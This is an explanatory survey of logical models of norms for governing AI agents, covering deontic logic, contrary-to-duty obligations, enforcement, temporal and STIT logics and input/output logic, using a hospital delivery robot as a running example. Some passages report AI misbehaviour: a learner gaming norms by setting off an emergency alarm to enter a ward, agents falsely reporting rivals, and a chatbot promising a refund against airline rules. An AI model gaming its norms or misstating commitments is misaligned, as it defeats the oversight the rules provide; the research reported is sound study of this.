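# Logical Models of Norms and Institutions for Governing AI Agents

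## Norms, normative systems and the agents they govern

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, may do or must not do, and the agent is able to violate it. Traffic laws, hospital regulations, contract terms and the custom of queuing are all norms. An agent is anything, such as a person, robot or computer program, that observes its surroundings and acts on them with some independence. A normative system is the set of norms that apply together in one domain, along with any priorities among them. An institution, such as a court or a marketplace, adds roles and procedures that structure how several agents deal with one another.

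Logical models express norms in a formal language with exact rules of inference. A program can then work out what an agent ought to do in a given situation and check afterwards whether the agent did it. The subject began in philosophy and legal theory. Computer scientists now use these models to govern robots, programs that learn by trial and error, and agents built on large language models.

### A delivery robot at night

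Suppose a hospital runs a robot that carries medicines and linen between departments, and gives it four rules:

- Night ban: between 22:00 and 06:00 the robot must not be in the ward.
- Warning duty: if the robot is in the ward in breach of the night ban, it must sound a warning.
- Emergency permission: in an emergency the robot may enter the ward at any hour.
- Delivery duty: the robot must deliver urgent medicine within thirty minutes of the order.

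Each of these is a regulative norm, meaning one that obliges, forbids or permits some conduct. (A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another, for instance by settling that a robot with two wheels over the threshold counts as being in the ward.)

The delivery duty is an obligation and the night ban is a prohibition. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission, writes O p for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not". A prohibition on p is an obligation that p be false, O¬p, and p is permissible when it is not prohibited, ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme back to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. It also distinguishes obligation from necessity. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but O p does not imply p, because people and machines break rules. A violation occurs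 when O p holds and p is false.

The definition just given treats permission as the absence of a prohibition, which logicians call weak permission. The robot has only this kind at noon, when no rule mentions the ward. The emergency permission is a strong permission, meaning that an explicit norm grants it, and it can override a prohibition. The distinction comes from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, as Hansen and van der Torre recount in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (2008). In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) defend it against logicians who doubt that it is needed. Their example is the sign "No admittance. Authorised personnel only", where the permission makes sense only as an exception to the ban. A strong permission can also block later prohibitions. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm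 Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, retell a story by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin in which a king permits hunting on Saturdays. His minister, who may issue commands but may not alter the king's, then forbids hunting all week. Saturday hunting stays lawful because of the king's permission, which a system that stored only prohibitions would not record.

All four of the hospital's rules are conditional norms, because each applies only in certain circumstances. Governatori and colleagues write conditional norms as defeasible rules, whose conclusions stand unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them. The night ban becomes Night ⇒ O ¬InWard. When the robot's clock shows that it is night, the rule yields a current obligation not to be in the ward. Deriving an obligation from a rule and a fact in this way is called detachment. The emergency permission is an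 exception to the ban, provided that the hospital ranks it higher. An example from Governatori and colleagues shows why the ranking matters. One rule keeps vehicles out of a park, another obliges them to enter in an emergency, and neither is ranked above the other. When both apply, the logic draws neither conclusion, so the driver has weak permission to enter and weak permission to stay out.

The warning duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force because the robot has violated another norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a person who ought to keep a promise and, having broken it, ought to apologise. Such duties caused serious problems for early deontic logics. Statutes often state the duty and the remedy together. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 bans credit activity without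 a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Governatori and colleagues encode such a pair as a single rule with the symbol ⊗. The robot's rule would be Night ⇒ O ¬InWard ⊗ Warn, which means that at night the robot must stay out of the ward and, if it fails to, must sound the warning.

The encoding of the norm affects whether the robot counts as compliant. Under the single rule, a robot that strays into the ward and sounds the warning still complies, though to a lower degree. Under two separate rules, it violates one and complies with the other, and its behavior over the night as a whole is not compliant. In an emergency, neither version requires the robot to sound a warning, because no ban is in force.

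Suppose that at two in the morning a nurse on the ward orders urgent medicine without declaring an emergency. The robot cannot meet the delivery duty without breaking the night ban. This is a norm conflict, in which complying with one norm requires violating another. The emergency permission creates no such conflict, because it lifts the ban. In some conflicts, one duty clearly overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who has agreed to meet someone for lunch when a child starts choking, and everyone agrees that the duty to the child overrides the lunch. If an agent has made incompatible promises to two friends, neither promise may override the other, and the agent will break one of them whatever it does.

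### Constraints, goals and rewards

Norms are easy to confuse with hard constraints, which engineers also use to control machines. A hard constraint makes an action impossible, so if the robot has no way to enter the ward, the night ban has nothing to regulate. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, compare a rule that no agent can break to a physical law such as the conservation of energy. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, treat norms as soft constraints because some agents will break the rules, and a specification that describes only lawful behaviour cannot include the warning or anything else that should follow a breach. Constraints represent permissions even less well, since they can rule out an action but cannot record that someone has authorised it.

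A goal is a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. The robot can abandon tonight's linen round because its battery is low without doing anything wrong, but the night ban applies whatever the robot is trying to achieve. Boella and colleagues take a similar contrast from the sociologist Göran Therborn, who distinguishes acting to do the right thing from acting as a means to an end.

A reward is a number that a program tries to make as large as possible. If breaking a rule only reduces the reward, a large enough gain can outweigh the violation. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) compared penalties with prohibitions on a simulated robot arm whose rules resemble the hospital's. The arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is off limits, a cube that ends up there must move to the nearest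 legal cell, and a green sign permits entry. One version of the agent ignored the rules. Another discarded every action that it predicted would put the cube in an illegal position. A third weighed violations against progress, counting each violation as half a cell's length of lost progress, so it would cross the centre whenever doing so brought the cube more than half a cell closer to its goal.

Each version of the agent made 400 runs. The agent that discarded illegal actions kept the whole cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of them, 5.9 times as often as the agent that ignored the rules. The agent that was penalized for illegal actions reached its goal far more often than it obeyed the rules. Even for the strictest agent, the ban constrained only its plans. The agent used a learned model to estimate the cube's position from camera images, and when the model erred, the cube could enter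 a forbidden cell. Adding a safety margin for this uncertainty raised compliance to 88.7%.

### Regimentation and enforcement

Regimentation governs agents by making violation impossible. Enforcement leaves violation possible but detects it and attaches consequences to it. Noriega and colleagues credit the underlying distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, and illustrate it with a bank that can program its ledger so that no account is overdrawn, but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for money he does not have. In the hospital, a lock that refuses the robot's badge at night would regiment the ban. A supervisor who reads the robot's movement log each morning and can take the robot out of service would enforce it.

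Some norms can only be enforced. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a library, which cannot regiment the norm that borrowers return books within two weeks. Where both methods are possible, the common view is that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Regimentation appeals to rule-makers because agents make mistakes, but the rules can also contain mistakes. If the hospital forgets the emergency clause when it programs the lock, the robot has to wait outside even when a patient needs it. Under enforcement, the robot could go in and the supervisor could excuse the violation afterwards.

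Enforcement works only if someone can observe the violation and the sanction is the right size. A small sanction does not deter, while a very large one can leave an agent that has already broken a norm with no reason to stop. Grossi and colleagues remark that researchers rarely study such assumptions formally.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), competing language-model agents read the norms in their instructions and can report one another, and a removed agent earns nothing from then on. The simplest mechanism removes every agent that a rival reports. Since one agent's gain is another's loss, agents then have a motive to report innocent rivals, so the paper also explores more robust mechanisms. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds the task of revising the norms themselves when the system fails under them, which neither regimentation nor enforcement covers.

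### Three kinds of agent

Classical research centred on the knowledge-based agent, which stores what it knows and wants as explicit symbols. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes the best-known design, the belief-desire-intention model. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the states it would like to achieve, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. The delivery robot might believe that it is 02:00, desire that clean linen reach every department, and intend to serve the surgical floor next. Because all of this is stored explicitly, a designer can add the night ban as another item, and the program can reason about it before acting. However, somebody has to supply the knowledge by hand, and the agent may not know what to do in a situation nobody foresaw.

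A reinforcement learner starts without such knowledge. It moves between states by choosing actions and receives numerical rewards. By trial and error, it adjusts its learned policy, a mapping from states to actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R. The states need not record whether it is night or whether the learner is in a ward, so a labelled Markov decision process adds a function L that attaches to each state the propositions true of it, for example L(s) = {night, in_ward}. A separate program can read these labels, infer that the learner has violated a norm, and report the violation to the learner.

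In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls such combinations of learning and deontic reasoning hybrid. Learning alone copes with complex environments but doesn't guarantee what the agent has learned, while deontic reasoning is transparent but struggles in large environments where the effects of actions are uncertain. Combining them can also fail through what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which the learner games the norms much as other learners game their rewards. For example, a robot that can set off the emergency alarm could do so to gain access to the ward without violating the night ban.

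A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. In *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Vos, Fornara and colleagues describe how the model acts. It writes code, other software runs that code in a controlled environment, and the result goes back to the model as text. The functions the model can call this way, such as a web search or a database query, are its tools. In the hospital, a language-model agent could run the night shift by calling a tool that sends the robot to a given room.

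A language-model agent seldom has its norms in logical form. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit logical rules of classical multi-agent systems with the natural-language norms of language-model agents, whose training has already biased them against harmful or uncooperative text. Dignum and Dignum's table comparing the two traditions marks norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled" in the newer one. Language-model agents have even more difficulty with norms that a group follows but has not written down. In *Reading the Room*, Liu and Nalisnick (2026) placed such agents in a community that debated questions. The norms governing access to the debate were invented so that the models could not know them from training. The baseline agents failed to learn these norms from interaction, even though doing so would have made their answers more accurate. When modules for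 inferring norms were added, the results depended heavily on the style of norm and on the model behind the module.

### How the field developed

Scholars in the Islamic world were comparing obligation with necessity by the tenth century. Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of obligation in 1926, and von Wright's work of 1951 established deontic logic as a branch of symbolic logic. Computer scientists adopted it to specify what should happen when software or its users behave illegally. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa wrote in 1993 that specifications often simply ruled such behaviour out, and so could not state how to handle it. Meanwhile, researchers studying groups of interacting programs were developing "social laws", constraints that a designer imposes to prevent failures of coordination.

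These lines of work came together in April 2005 at a symposium in Hatfield, England, organised by Boella and colleagues. The symposium produced the first definition of a normative multi-agent system, in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the normative system specifies how, and how far, agents may change the norms. A second workshop, at the German research centre Schloss Dagstuhl in 2007, shifted the emphasis to the mechanisms by which agents communicate, create and enforce norms and detect violations.

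In the summer of 2025, 36 researchers met at Dagstuhl to discuss topics including language-model agents. One working group imagined two academics who are travelling to the same seminar and have agreed to meet on the Sunday evening to share a taxi. Utrecht University requires one of them to take the train for trips under 700 kilometres, and the University of São Paulo requires the other to fly economy. If the train is late, an agent has to weigh the train rule against the promised meeting and tell the taxi firm. De Vos and colleagues report that the group judged the language-model agents of the time to have no social awareness of this kind.

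The group left open whether a separate component should check the model's output against the norms or add the norms to the model's prompt beforehand. It was also unclear whether a model can recognise when it is making a commitment, as an Air Canada chatbot did when it told a customer he could apply for a refund that the airline's rules did not allow. Testing is difficult too, because an agent's proper behaviour may come from either the added component or the underlying model.

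### From written norm to sanction

Governing an agent by norms takes several steps. In the delivery robot's case, someone at the hospital first writes the night ban in a language with an exact meaning. At 02:00 the robot's clock and sensors supply the facts, and an inference program detaches the obligation to stay out of the ward. The robot then decides whether to comply, and it may enter if it ranks the urgent medicine higher. A monitor compares the robot's action with the obligation in force. If the robot has violated the ban, it must sound the warning, and the supervisor may impose a sanction such as a week out of service. An error in one step can affect later ones. If the robot's map places it in the corridor when it is in the ward, the inference program still detaches the right obligation, but the robot believes it is complying, and a monitor that relies on the same map detects no violation.

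## Modal logics of obligation and where they fail

To infer what the delivery robot ought to do, a program needs rules of inference for the operator O. The best-known set is standard deontic logic, which descends from von Wright's 1951 system and is based on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In modal logic, a statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world, where a possible world is a complete way that things could be. Standard deontic logic uses only the ideal worlds, in which everyone meets every obligation, so O p is true if p is true in all of those.

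A model consists of a set of worlds, a list of what is true in each, and a relation that links each world to the worlds that are ideal by its standards. A statement p is permissible if it is true in at least one of those ideal worlds. This matches the definition of weak permission as ¬O¬p, the dual of obligation. At 02:00 the night ban holds because the robot is outside the ward in every ideal world. It still holds if the robot is inside, since the actual world need not be ideal.

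Two axioms are central. The formula p → q is a material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false.

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If every ideal world satisfies both p → q and p, every ideal world satisfies q.
- Axiom D: O p → ¬O¬p. Each world has at least one ideal world linked to it, and p and ¬p cannot both be true there.

Another rule, necessitation, makes every theorem obligatory. Together with K, it implies that if p logically entails q, then O p entails O q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an example Alf Ross published in 1941. If you ought to mail a letter, it follows that you ought to mail it or burn it, and you can satisfy the second obligation by burning it. Some logicians think the inference is harmless and only sounds odd. But it would matter in a program that gave the robot credit for each obligation it satisfied,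 because the robot could earn credit by destroying the medicine it should have delivered.

### Chisholm's example

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man whose neighbours need help. Here h stands for "he goes to help" and t for "he tells them he is coming". The first four lines below are Chisholm's premises, and the rest is the derivation.

1. O h: he ought to go.
2. O(h → t): it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them.
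3. ¬h → O¬t: if he does not go, he ought not to tell them.
4. ¬h: he does not go.
5. O(h → t) → (O h → O t), by axiom K.
6. O h → O t, from 2 and 5.
7. O t, from 1 and 6.
8. O¬t, from 3 and 4.
9. O t → ¬O¬t, by axiom D.
10. ¬O¬t, from 7 and 9, which contradicts 8.

The four premises describe an ordinary situation and sound consistent in English. The translation seems the likely source of the contradiction, because lines 2 and 3 place the operator differently. Making them uniform removes the contradiction but makes one premise redundant, whereas in English none of the four statements follows from the others. If line 3 becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from O h, because "if he does not go, he does not tell them" is true in any world in which he goes. By the same reasoning, O h entails that it ought to be that if he does not go, he burns down their house. If line 2 instead becomes h → O t, it follows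 from line 4, because a material conditional with a false condition is true whatever comes after the arrow.

Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, find this pattern in the Contract Net, a protocol that software agents use to divide up work. One agent announces a problem, all the others must bid, and then one of them must receive the contract. If any of them does not bid, the contract must not be awarded. When one agent refuses to bid, standard deontic logic implies that awarding the contract is both obligatory and forbidden.

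The hospital's rules cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the robot is in the ward at night. The night ban gives O ¬InWard and the warning duty gives O Warn. These are consistent, but the logic combines them into O(¬InWard ∧ Warn), where ∧ means "and". This means the robot ought to be outside the ward while also sounding the warning that it is inside. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. It arises because the ideal worlds contain no violations, so they are a poor guide to what the robot should do after one.

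### Conflicts of obligation

Axiom D also excludes genuine conflicts of obligation. Two incompatible promises, to meet Jones and not to meet him, translate as O j and O¬j, which D makes contradictory. Without D the two obligations are consistent, but together they still make everything obligatory. Since ¬j entails j → r for any r, O¬j gives O(j → r), and with O j and axiom K this yields O r. Deleting D also fails to resolve Chisholm's example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because lines 7 and 8 still put the man in a dilemma that the English premises do not contain.

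The robot's conflict at two in the morning is less direct. Delivering the medicine and staying out of the ward are logically compatible, but the layout of the hospital makes it impossible to do both. Standard deontic logic can represent this conflict without contradiction unless it includes the principle that whatever is obligatory is possible. The contradiction then returns because the logic combines the two duties into a duty to do both, which the robot cannot do.

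A more thorough repair is to stop merging separate obligations into one. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic*, ranks worlds by value and recovers standard deontic logic when, among other conditions, any two worlds are comparable. Without these conditions he obtains a weaker logic called P, which allows obligations to conflict but also loses harmless inferences. For example, if I ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if I visit him, we cannot conclude in P that I ought to give him the letter.

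### Ranking worlds by preference

The man in Chisholm's example needs to know what is best given that he is staying at home. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) argues that duty depends on the best world we can reach from this one rather than on a perfect world. Bengt Hansson in 1969, and David Lewis a few years later, made conditional obligation the basic notion and defined it by a ranking of worlds. O(q | p), read as "q is obligatory given p", is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional obligation is one whose condition is trivially true.

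Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, give a ranking for a variant of the example. With Chisholm's letters, it runs from best to worst as follows:

h ∧ t > h ∧ ¬t > ¬h ∧ ¬t > ¬h ∧ t

In the best world overall, he both goes and tells them. In the best world where he stays at home, he keeps quiet. All three norms are true, none follows from the others, and adding the fact ¬h produces no contradiction.

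In this logic, O¬t does not follow from ¬h and O(¬t | ¬h), because the unconditional obligation still depends on the best worlds overall. The logic does support O t, so the man at home has a duty to announce a visit he will not make. Logicians distinguish factual detachment, which infers O q from O(q | p) and the fact p, from deontic detachment, which infers O q from O(q | p) and the obligation O p. Accepting both without restriction brings back O t and O¬t together. Loewer and Belzer conclude in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that each of the two main kinds of conditional operator captures only part of what "ought" means.

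Unrestricted factual detachment also has a problem case, which James Forrester published in 1984. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and that he will kill her, although he could still refrain. Factual detachment then implies that he ought to kill her gently. A common compromise permits the inference only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. This suits the delivery robot, since crossing the threshold settles the breach and triggers the duty to warn, but merely planning to enter does not. However, the program now needs a model of what the robot can still change, which the ranking alone does not supply.

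José Carmo and Andrew Jones built such a model in 2002, with separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. In the broken promise case, the ideal obligation is to keep the promise and not apologise, and the actual obligation is to apologise. A monitor could use the ideal obligation to record the violation while the agent acts on the actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that the obligations differ only in when they are in force.

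Pigozzi and van der Torre report that contrary-to-duty examples are always the first test of a new deontic logic. Some researchers consider the problem exhausted, but others still propose solutions. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) encodes obligations as global constraints in answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and presents this as a simple way to resolve the old paradoxes.

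### Obligation as the avoidance of a violation

In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson proposed to do without a special operator for obligation. He added a single proposition to ordinary modal logic, here written V, for "a violation has occurred". (His own first reading was closer to "someone is liable to a sanction".) With □ for "necessarily", the definition is:

O p = □(¬p → V)

The night ban becomes □(InWard → V), which means that, necessarily, if the robot is in the ward, a violation has occurred. One further axiom ensures that violation is avoidable. Stig Kanger independently reached an equivalent definition using a proposition for "all normative demands are met".

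The reduction is convenient because V is an ordinary proposition that a program can check, but it is less clear whether it explains obligation. If V means that someone has failed to do what was obligatory, the definition is circular. The reduction also reproduces every theorem of standard deontic logic, so Chisholm's contradiction remains, and it adds others, including the theorem that whatever is necessary is obligatory. If the robot's motor fails inside the ward and □ means "unavoidable now", being in the ward becomes obligatory and the ban lapses.

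A single V also cannot distinguish one breach from another. V is already true in every world where the robot is in the ward at night, whether or not it sounds the warning. The duty to sound the warning therefore has no effect unless each norm has its own violation proposition.

John-Jules Meyer applied the idea to actions in 1988, using dynamic logic, which computer scientists had developed to reason about programs. The formula [α]V means that performing action α always leads to a state of violation, so α is forbidden. If not performing α always leads to V, α is obligatory. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) traces later work in temporal logic to Meyer's work. It also notes that the early system could not represent several violations of the same norm. A robot that entered the ward on three nights would have the same record as one that entered once.

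### Norms in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic can represent repeated violations, because its formulas describe a run, an infinite sequence of states. G p means that p is true now and in every later state, and F p means that p is true now or in some later state. Engineers already had software for checking such formulas against models of hardware and programs, and many researchers began to write norms in the same language. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that linear temporal logic may not be suitable for the norms of real law.

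His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian legislation, with three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information (A) without a court order (C).
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) is a defence.
- Nobody may collect medical information (D) unless they have permission to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it unread is a legal defence that excuses the company for collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so its collection of medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all of them agreed.

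He then translates the act. Prohibitions become G¬A and G¬D. Since permission is the dual of obligation, and F is the dual of G, permission to do A becomes F A. The symbol ⊗ again pairs a duty with its remedy, and here ¬A ⊗ B holds if A never happens, or if A happens at some point and B happens then or later. The result is four formulas:

- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G¬A → G¬D
- N4: F A → F D

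The company's conduct satisfies all four formulas. N1 holds because the company destroyed the data, and N2 holds because there was no court order. N3 was meant to express the ban on collecting medical information, but it holds because its condition is false, since the company did collect personal information. N4 holds because both A and D happened. A checker using these formulas would pass conduct that every lawyer condemned.

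Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", so N2 and N4 misstate the act. They describe the violating runs directly:

F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

The formula is true of a run if, at some point, there is no court order and someone collects either medical information or personal information that nobody later destroys. The company's run satisfies it at the moment of collection. Two other formulas describe the runs that comply fully and the runs in which destroying the information repairs every breach. Each possible run falls into exactly one of these three classes.

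Governatori had conceded that his paradox defeats only one formalisation. He had also anticipated this sort of reply, and objected that a person must work out which norms apply, and when, before writing down the runs that violate them. The formula supports his objection. The third section of the act refers to permission to collect personal information, but the formula refers to a court order, because Alechina and colleagues had already inferred that a court order is the only source of permission. If parliament added a second source, such as the person's consent, somebody would have to find and rewrite every formula that depended on that inference.

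Both sides are right about different tasks. Temporal logic can express exactly when a run violates a norm, which monitoring requires and later methods for training learning agents use. It does not derive that condition from the text of the act. Alechina and colleagues note that a real act would set a deadline for destroying the data. Without one, a monitor could never establish that the company had failed to destroy the data, since it might still do so later.

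### What an agent sees to

A formula about a single run leaves out what the agent could have done instead. STIT logic, short for "sees to it that", represents these alternatives by modelling time as a tree that branches towards the future. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is one complete path through it. At each moment, an agent's available actions divide the histories through that moment into groups. By acting, the agent selects one group, while chance and other agents determine which history in that group occurs. The agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history in the chosen group.

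In a 2001 book, John Horty showed a problem with defining "the agent ought to see to it that A" as "it ought to be that the agent sees to it that A". In his example, an agent with five dollars can gamble, ending up with ten dollars or nothing, or can decline and keep the five. The best history is the one that ends with ten dollars, and in that history the agent gambles. So it ought to be that the agent gambles, and the definition then implies that the agent ought to gamble, although the example gives no reason to do so.

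Horty's dominance account compares actions rather than single histories. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) defines action K′ as at least as good as action K if, for any given combination of choices by the other agents, every history that K′ leaves open is worth at least as much as every history that K leaves open. K′ dominates K if K′ is at least as good as K but K is not at least as good as K′. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and the agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. In the gambling case, neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and the agent is obliged neither to gamble nor to refrain.

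The account is too cautious. It uses no probabilities, so its verdict would be the same if the gamble paid off 99 times in 100. In another of Horty's examples, two drivers meet on a one-lane road and will collide unless exactly one of them swerves. On this account, neither driver is obliged to swerve or to stay on course. After a crash a driver may say "I ought to have swerved", but that judgement is made in hindsight, when the other driver's choice is known.

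The logic handles contrary-to-duty obligations better. Shea-Blymyer considers a rule for holiday cottages under which there must be no fence, but any fence must be white. Suppose having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. The owner ought to have no fence, and among the actions that lead to a fence, the best is to have a white one. Both norms hold without contradiction, even if the owner puts up a fence. The model fails if every available action guarantees a fence, because the owner then ought to see to it that there is one, which contradicts the ban. The logic also cannot represent a real dilemma between two equally good but incompatible actions, because it gives the agent no obligation to perform either.

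An agent's own future choices pose a further difficulty. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never get round to it if he agreed. In Horty's version, accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it 0, and declining 5. He ought to accept if the analysis covers the whole sequence of choices, but decline if it takes his later failure as given. Horty's logic can express either verdict, depending on how much of the tree the modeller includes, but does not settle which is right. Work on this family of logics continues, for instance in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), and one method for training reinforcement learners builds on it.

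### Norms without truth values

All of these logics treat an obligation as true or false at a world, a moment or a run, but norms themselves do not seem to be true or false. "John, leave the room!", for example, is a demand, not a description. If logical inference carries truth from premises to conclusions, norms that lack a truth value cannot be premises or conclusions. Yet people often draw conclusions from norms, as when a nurse infers from the hospital's rules that a particular robot must leave the ward. This puzzle is called Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who raised it in the 1930s.

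The usual answer distinguishes a norm from a statement about norms. An official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" can create a permission by saying so. A passer-by who uses the same words reports that a permission exists, and the report can be false. On this view, the formulas of deontic logic are reports, and O ¬InWard is true at 02:00 because the hospital has issued a night ban.

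This saves the logic but leaves out the norms. A model of standard deontic logic contains ideal worlds and no rules, so it cannot show which rule produced an obligation, or what would change if the hospital repealed one. Standard deontic logic also fixes in advance how a set of rules generates obligations. If one rule requires p and another requires q, then p ∧ q is always required, although this should depend on the normative system. Braga and colleagues respond by making each norm a world in the model, at which statements about the agents can be true or false. Input/output logic represents each norm as a pair, consisting of a condition and what is required when that condition holds, and gives the pair no truth value.

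## Input/output logic: norms as rules that produce obligations

Input/output logic represents the hospital's rules as instructions that produce obligations, and computes which obligations they produce in a given situation. *Input/Output Logics* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2000) developed it as a general theory of processes that resemble inference but do not normally return their inputs as outputs. The theory also covers goals and preferences, though most later work concerns norms.

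A norm in this logic is a pair (a, x). The body a describes a situation, and the head x describes what ought to be the case in it. The night ban becomes (Night, ¬InWard). Both parts are ordinary statements, but the pair is not, so nobody can negate it or join it to another pair with "and". This avoids Jørgensen's dilemma, because inference takes place only among the statements. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) describes logic as the "secretarial assistant" of a set of norms, which prepares the facts for the norms and unpacks the obligations they produce. Suppose the robot knows that its clock reads 02:00 and that 02:00 falls at night. Logic derives the fact Night, the norm turns it into the obligation ¬InWard, and logic then derives what follows from ¬InWard, for instance that the robot must not be charging its battery in the ward.

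The pair (Night, ¬InWard) differs from the material conditional Night → ¬InWard. If the robot is in the ward at night, the facts contradict the conditional. With the pair, the facts include InWard and the output includes ¬InWard, and this mismatch is the violation. The conditional also lets classical logic infer from InWard that it is not night. The pair does not allow this inference, and a norm about robots should not yield a conclusion about the time.

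### Four output operations

Let N be a set of norms and let the input A be a set of statements about the situation. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from A in classical logic, and N(A) is the set of heads of those norms whose bodies are in A. The simplest operation, out1, derives the consequences of the facts, collects the heads of the norms that apply, and derives the consequences of those heads:

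out1(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

The other three operations consider several ways of extending the input and keep only the output that all of them share, which the symbol ⋂ expresses:

- out2(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete}
- out3(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(B)) : A ⊆ B, B = Cn(B), N(B) ⊆ B}
- out4(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(V)) : A ⊆ V, N(V) ⊆ V, V complete}

A complete set contains, for every statement, either the statement or its negation. (The set of all statements also counts as complete, which covers contradictory inputs.) With out2, a program can therefore reason by cases, filling in the unknown facts in every possible way and keeping the obligations that arise in every case. The condition N(B) ⊆ B in out3 makes every head in the output available as input, so one obligation can trigger another. The last operation, out4, combines reasoning by cases with this reuse of outputs.

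Five rules for deriving new pairs from old ones describe the same operations:

- Strengthening the input (SI): from (a, x), derive (b, x) if b entails a.
- Conjoining outputs (AND): from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x ∧ y).
- Weakening the output (WO): from (a, x), derive (a, y) if x entails y.
- Disjoining inputs (OR): from (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a ∨ b, x), where ∨ means "or".
- Cumulative transitivity (CT): from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), derive (a, y).

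The rules SI, AND and WO, together with the pair (⊤, ⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, are enough for out1. Adding OR gives out2, adding CT gives out3, and adding both gives out4.

*The Input/Output Logic Framework* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) compares the operations on a set of norms of the form N = {(a, x), (b, x), (x, z)}. In the hospital, a could be "the fire alarm sounds", b "the power fails", x "the robot returns to its dock" and z "the robot unlocks its drawers". The table gives the output without its further logical consequences.

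| Operation | Rules added to SI, AND and WO | Input a | Input a ∨ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| out1 | none | x | only tautologies |
| out2 | OR | x | x |
| out3 | CT | x and z | only tautologies |
| out4 | OR and CT | x and z | x and z |

The input a ∨ b describes a robot that receives an alert but cannot tell whether it means a fire or a power cut. Under out1 and out3, the robot has no duty to act, because neither rule's body follows from what the robot knows. Under out2 and out4, it must return to its dock, because it would have to do so in either case.

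Even out4 does not combine results from different cases. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) mistakenly lists z in the output of out4 for the norms (a, x), (b, y) and (x ∧ y, z) with the input a ∨ b. If a is true and b is false, the norms produce x but not y, so the third norm need not apply. The output contains x ∨ y and its consequences. It would contain z if the third norm were (x ∨ y, z).

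### Objections to weakening and transitivity

WO brings back Ross's problem with the letter, because it derives (⊤, Mail ∨ Burn) from (⊤, Mail). It also derives a separate obligation to do each of two things from an obligation to do them together. Parent and van der Torre (2014), in *"Sing and Dance!" Input/Output Logics without Weakening*, take up the objection that an order to sing and dance may require only the combination, in which case singing alone does not obey half of it. They replace WO with a rule that allows replacing a head only with a logically equivalent one.

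Some form of transitivity seems necessary, because legal codes are divided into parts that refer to one another. Parent and van der Torre's example is a penal law that puts grand larceny on a person's criminal record and an administrative law that requires a clean record for public office. Unless the two laws can be chained, the theft does not bar the thief from office. But CT allows too much chaining. In an example they take from the philosopher John Broome, you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you exercise hard every day, you ought to eat heartily. CT concludes that you ought to eat heartily even if you never exercise. For the hospital robot, out3 would make unlocking the drawers obligatory as soon as the fire alarm sounds, even if the robot had stalled in a corridor where anyone passing could take the medicines.

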